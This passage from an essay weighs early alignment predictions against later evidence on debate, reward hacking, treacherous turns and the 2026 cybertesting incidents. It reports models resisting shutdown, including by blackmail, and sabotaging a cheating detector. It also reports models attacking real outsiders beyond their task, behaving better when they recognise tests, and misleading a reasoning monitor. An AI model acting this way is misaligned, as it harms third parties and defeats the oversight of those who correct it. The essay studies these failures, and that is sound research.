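Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%, and it now looks much higher. The strongest systems of late 2026 are neural networks that developers train on enormous amounts of data and then improve with RL. Their main design, the transformer, appeared a year after his essay, but it was an engineering improvement that required no new theory of intelligence. Whether or not these systems count as AGI, known methods have made them much more capable than most experts expected in 2016. Training on human preferences has also made them helpful, though it works best where people can recognise a good answer.

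Language models also made it possible to test debate in words. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. This is better evidence than the experiment with digits. But the debaters' advantage was that they had read the story, whereas a superhuman system might reason in ways the judge cannot follow.

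*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) challenges the assumption that judges respond to the truth. A language model wrote the debate speeches from two separate plans. One fixed the evidence and the conclusion, and the other controlled how the speech connected them, so the style of an argument could change while its content stayed the same. If style alone can change the verdict, an honest debater may lose even when the opponent invents no evidence.

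A dishonest debater may also make an argument so large that the honest one knows it is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, and in 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a new form of debate to avoid it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues the theoretical work by considering how much of the judge's time a debate needs.

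*EnsemW2S* (2025) tested a related approach, in which several weak models together supervise a stronger one. Combining the weak models' predictions improved the stronger model on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. The weak models stand in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. But researchers can check the results of these experiments against known answers, which people supervising a superhuman system often could not do.

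*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) set out what a company would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. It would have to show that the agent is good at debate, that being good at debate makes the agent mostly honest, that the agent stays honest in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. Seven years after the experiment with digits, several of the research problems behind this argument were still open.

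MIRI's search for new foundations went worse. In 2020 it reported that its leaders thought the programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. Two years later, Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that people would have to align a dangerously capable AI on the first try, because one failure would be fatal. MIRI then shifted its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Christiano had written in 2016 that AI researchers would probably want very strong evidence that alignment was infeasible before they seriously discussed this kind of coordination. MIRI had arguments for its view but not evidence of that strength.

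## Do experiments on present systems bear on superintelligence?

Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt partly because they think experiments on systems that cannot overpower people reveal little about how to control a system that can. Amodei and colleagues, however, expected the experiments they proposed in 2016 to help with long-term risks as well as immediate ones. By late 2026, AI systems were capable enough for researchers to test some expectations from both sides.

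### The case for learning from weak systems

If a failure does not result from a system's limited capability, it will probably persist in more capable systems. A boat that circles a lagoon for points and a coding agent that rewrites its own tests are very different systems, but both exploit a faulty reward, and making a system more capable does not correct its reward.

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2016 agenda, found support for this view in biology. The phage group, who helped to found molecular biology, studied viruses that infect bacteria because these were the simplest model they could find. Some biologists doubted that anything so simple would teach them much about complex organisms, yet many of the group's findings about genes turned out to hold for people too. Other facts about bacteria, such as that they reproduce by dividing in two, do not hold for people. The findings about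 genes carried over because bacteria and people inherited the same basic chemistry, so the comparison applies to AI only if future systems share their basic methods with present ones, as successive systems have so far.

Researchers also need practice with the methods they develop. Christiano, Ibarz and their colleagues had to run their methods to discover that a reward model must keep learning as the agent improves.

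Christiano argues that most approaches to alignment allow this kind of early check. If a method relies on understanding a network's internal workings, researchers can test whether they understand a network that is not yet dangerous. He recommends methods with no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic. This is a useful standard for choosing a method, although nobody can be sure they have thought of every reason it might break.

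### When larger systems behave differently

Steinhardt (2022) did not expect every trend to continue. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* draws on "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a change in quantity can produce unexpected changes in kind. A little uranium does nothing special, for example, but enough of it packed densely together starts a nuclear reaction. Similarly, deep learning usually performs worse than simpler methods when data and computing power are scarce, so an experimenter who compared the two on a small scale in 1990 would have wrongly favored the simpler methods.

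In 2023 Steinhardt suggested two rules for predicting new behaviour. The first is that an ability will probably appear if it would help a system score better in training, even if present systems show little of it. The second is that complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as systems grow and learn from more data. Both rules gave him reason to expect deception. A system rewarded for pleasing people can begin with flattery and move on to more elaborate ways of misleading them.

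Some apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score models. According to Stanford HAI, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that sudden leaps disappeared when they used measures that treated smaller models more fairly. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of such tasks. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model has improved steadily at each step. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said in Quanta Magazine that scoring does not fully explain the jumps, because some remain even on one-step tasks or with smoother measures.

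For safety, Schaeffer's point is only partly reassuring. Testers who measure each step separately may foresee a dangerous ability. But an attack that needs ten steps does harm only when all ten succeed, and a modest gain in skill at each step can take the attack from almost never working to working more than half the time.

### Good behaviour from an agent that is waiting

Bostrom's treacherous turn is an abrupt change that the agent itself causes. In *Superintelligence* he imagined developers seeing smarter systems cause fewer accidents over many years and reasonably concluding that intelligence makes AI safer. That conclusion would be wrong for an agent clever enough to realise that people will retrain it or shut it down if it reveals its aims.

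Testing such an agent may be useless. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to the agent, a successful rebellion 100 and a failed one nothing. The agent then rebels only if its chance of success is above 10%. If that chance stays at 5% throughout testing, developers can run 10,000 tests without seeing a rebellion and learn nothing about what the agent will do when its chance reaches 15%.

Bostrom also described a treacherous turn that involves no deceit. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy may at first find that good work is the best way to do this. Later it may discover that it could instead put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong earlier, because the AI had not yet thought of the plan.

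In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that alignment has to succeed on the first try. Developers can learn from their mistakes only until an AI becomes able to kill everyone and stop people from correcting it. They compared this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually cannot reach after launch. A run of successes with weak systems may even increase the danger by giving developers the confidence to build the system on which their method fails.

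The best reply to this calculation is that its agent never misjudges its chances. Real systems acquire their abilities unevenly, so some will probably try to deceive people before they are good at it. If the agent overestimated its chances in one test out of a thousand, 10,000 tests would produce about ten rebellions. Christiano also thinks researchers could reproduce a treacherous turn on a small scale. They could put increasingly capable systems under an overseer that corrects any cheating but that a sufficiently capable system could disable. If weaker systems behaved well and a stronger one disabled the overseer, with no failed attempts in between, developers would have harmless but alarming evidence of a treacherous turn.

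Sceptics can answer that an early warning helps only if developers respond to it well. Training away each clumsy attempt at deception may remove the motive, or it may leave a system that misbehaves only when nobody will notice, and the next test would give the same result in either case. Ofria's self-copying programs became harder to catch in this way without any intention to deceive. Demonstrating the danger also does not show how to prevent it. And if the first capable deceiver is far more capable than its predecessors, there may be no clumsy attempts to learn from, so much of the dispute is about whether progress will be gradual.

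### Expectations and outcomes

Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, but later systems have provided evidence on several ideas that researchers held between 2016 and 2019. The last column of the table shows whether an experiment or a theoretical argument from that time had pointed to the outcome.

| Expectation in 2016–2019 | What happened later | What foresaw the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agents will exploit faulty rewards | Language-model agents cheated on programming, chess and security tasks | Early experiment |
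| Human comparisons can teach behaviour that nobody can write a formula for | The method helped to make chatbots useful, and also made some of them flatter users | Early experiment |
| An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown | Some models disabled a shutdown program so they could finish a task | Early theory |
| An agent may behave well only during tests | Newer models often recognised safety tests and misbehaved less in them, but nobody showed that they were waiting for a chance to rebel | Early theory, in part |
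| Reward hacking is a fault in a particular task | Models that learned to cheat in training also deceived and sabotaged in other settings | Neither |

Early experiments were a better guide than theory to failures that researchers had already produced in a simple form. The robot hand that seemed to hold a ball, for example, had shown that training on human judgments can reward appearances. Theory was more useful for anticipating motives that no agent of the time could have. The gridworld agent learned to block interruptions only after many of them had reduced its reward. Theorists had expected an agent to work out the value of staying on without that experience, and later models sometimes behaved as if they had done so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests, set in fictional scenarios, in which models from across the industry blackmailed engineers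 to avoid shutdown.

These results do not confirm the whole theory. The agents in MIRI's papers pursued one goal consistently, while the behaviour of language models changes with the wording of their instructions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of research sabotage in four leading models, though such a result is weaker evidence if a model can tell it is being tested.

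The "neither" in the last row is debatable. Hubinger's group had explained in 2019 how training could give a network an unintended goal, but they had not predicted that a habit of cheating on programming exercises would by itself cause other kinds of misbehaviour.

### How cheating spread to other behaviour

In a controlled study in 2024, Anthropic researchers tested whether specification gaming could lead to worse behaviour. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model altered the code in 45 of 32,768 trials without having been trained to. This showed that the behaviour could spread, but it was rare, and the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage it.

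An Anthropic study published in November 2025 came closer to how companies train their products. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on tasks from Anthropic's training programme that they knew were open to those cheats. They did not train it to misbehave in any other way.

As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on every test of wider misbehaviour. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with people who had harmful plans. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training with human feedback on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

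One surprisingly effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but most of its wider misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers thought that a model normally learns to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks the association. The experiment needed a model trained on human writing. It is hard to see how anyone could have discovered the effect with a boat-racing agent, which had learned nothing about human ideas of right and wrong.

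The researchers chose tasks with known loopholes and told the model about them, so the study shows what learning to cheat can lead to, but not how often ordinary training has the same effect. Anthropic found further evidence in September 2026, when it simulated a simplified version of the attack that OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face. None of eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

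### Real targets during the tests of 2026

The question stopped being hypothetical in 2026. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic had disabled its safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal in such tests.

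The models often reasoned that the outside systems were part of the simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and in July described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue the task.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers replayed parts of its run with clearer evidence that the outside systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could recognise the evidence but failed to use that ability well in the middle of a difficult task.

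In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered another incident in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The worst attempt targeted a volunteer's software project. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

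*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation, with up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The more of this information Mythos 5 had, the more often it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did in three of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that they would be harming someone.

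Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that an agent can understand what people want and still not do it, and the AISI results are an example. However, the incidents do not suggest that the AIs had secret ambitions. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence in its four cases. One research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, although it usually carried on when researchers replayed the run. Focusing narrowly on finishing the task was enough to cause the trouble, as in the accidents Amodei and colleagues described in 2016.

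Anthropic called the incidents "valuable warning shots", and they are the sort of early, visible failure that Christiano had expected. But the warnings came late because the company's tests before release had missed the problem. Those tests had never combined conflicting signs of whether the setting was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. The company's first search of past records also missed one of the four incidents. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Other developers can benefit from such warnings only if they search as thoroughly and publish what they find.

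### What carries over to stronger systems?

A problem in weak systems can also occur in strong ones, even if the method for solving it does not carry over. How often testers observe the problem may carry over less well than either the problem or the method.

The problems have carried over best. Reward hacking has survived the change from small game-playing agents to language models, and testers have been able to observe the shutdown problem that *Corrigibility* raised. Problems also change form. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the risk is different in kind for models that can reason about how people evaluate them, which the boat could not do. New problems appear as well. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. It is therefore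 reasonable to expect a superintelligence built with similar methods to have the known problems unless someone has solved them, but the list is probably incomplete.

Methods have a more mixed record. The central idea of learning from comparisons carried over from simulated robots to chatbots. Training can also reduce the faults behind the 2026 incidents. Anthropic had some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left an early set of them out of Mythos 5's training, partly because staff found the version trained without them more usable, and later called this a mistake. The company then trained another version from the same halfway point with a wider set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

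Monitoring did worse. An Anthropic monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. By Christiano's standard this is a dangerous weakness, since a more capable model's reasoning may be more persuasive just when its actions do more harm. The developers could find the weakness and begin to correct it because the failure was survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection concerns a later system whose first failure would not be survivable, and no result from 2026 answers that objection.

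Of the findings from experiments on present systems, measured rates of behavior carry over least well to more capable ones. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in none. But GPT-5.5's reasoning usually cited practical obstacles as grounds for not attacking, and mentioned harm or the rules of the exercise less often. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attacked in 7% and 32% of runs. GPT-5.5 was not hiding anything, but a developer who had taken its zero rate as a measure of good intentions would have been badly surprised by these later models.

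Anthropic's newer models scored between 0% and 1%, and they mostly gave harm or the rules as their reason. Yet they suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. Suppose, for example, that a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them, but attacks in 5% of the rest. Testers will measure an attack rate of 1%, but the rate in real use will be 5% if nothing makes the model suspect a test.

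Tests can also overstate how badly a model would behave. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might have been more careful with a real target. Simulations of similar situations can also produce different results. Claude Opus 5 attacked in 1% of AISI's runs but took harmful actions in roughly 30% of Anthropic's, partly because the two teams built different scenarios and counted different actions. Ordinary use provides another check on the published figures. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that some Claude models behaved much worse in practice than Anthropic's reports had suggested.

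A rate of zero can mean that a model respects the limits of its task, that it could not carry out the attack, or that it recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to tell these explanations apart, and had no independent way to check whether that reasoning was accurate.
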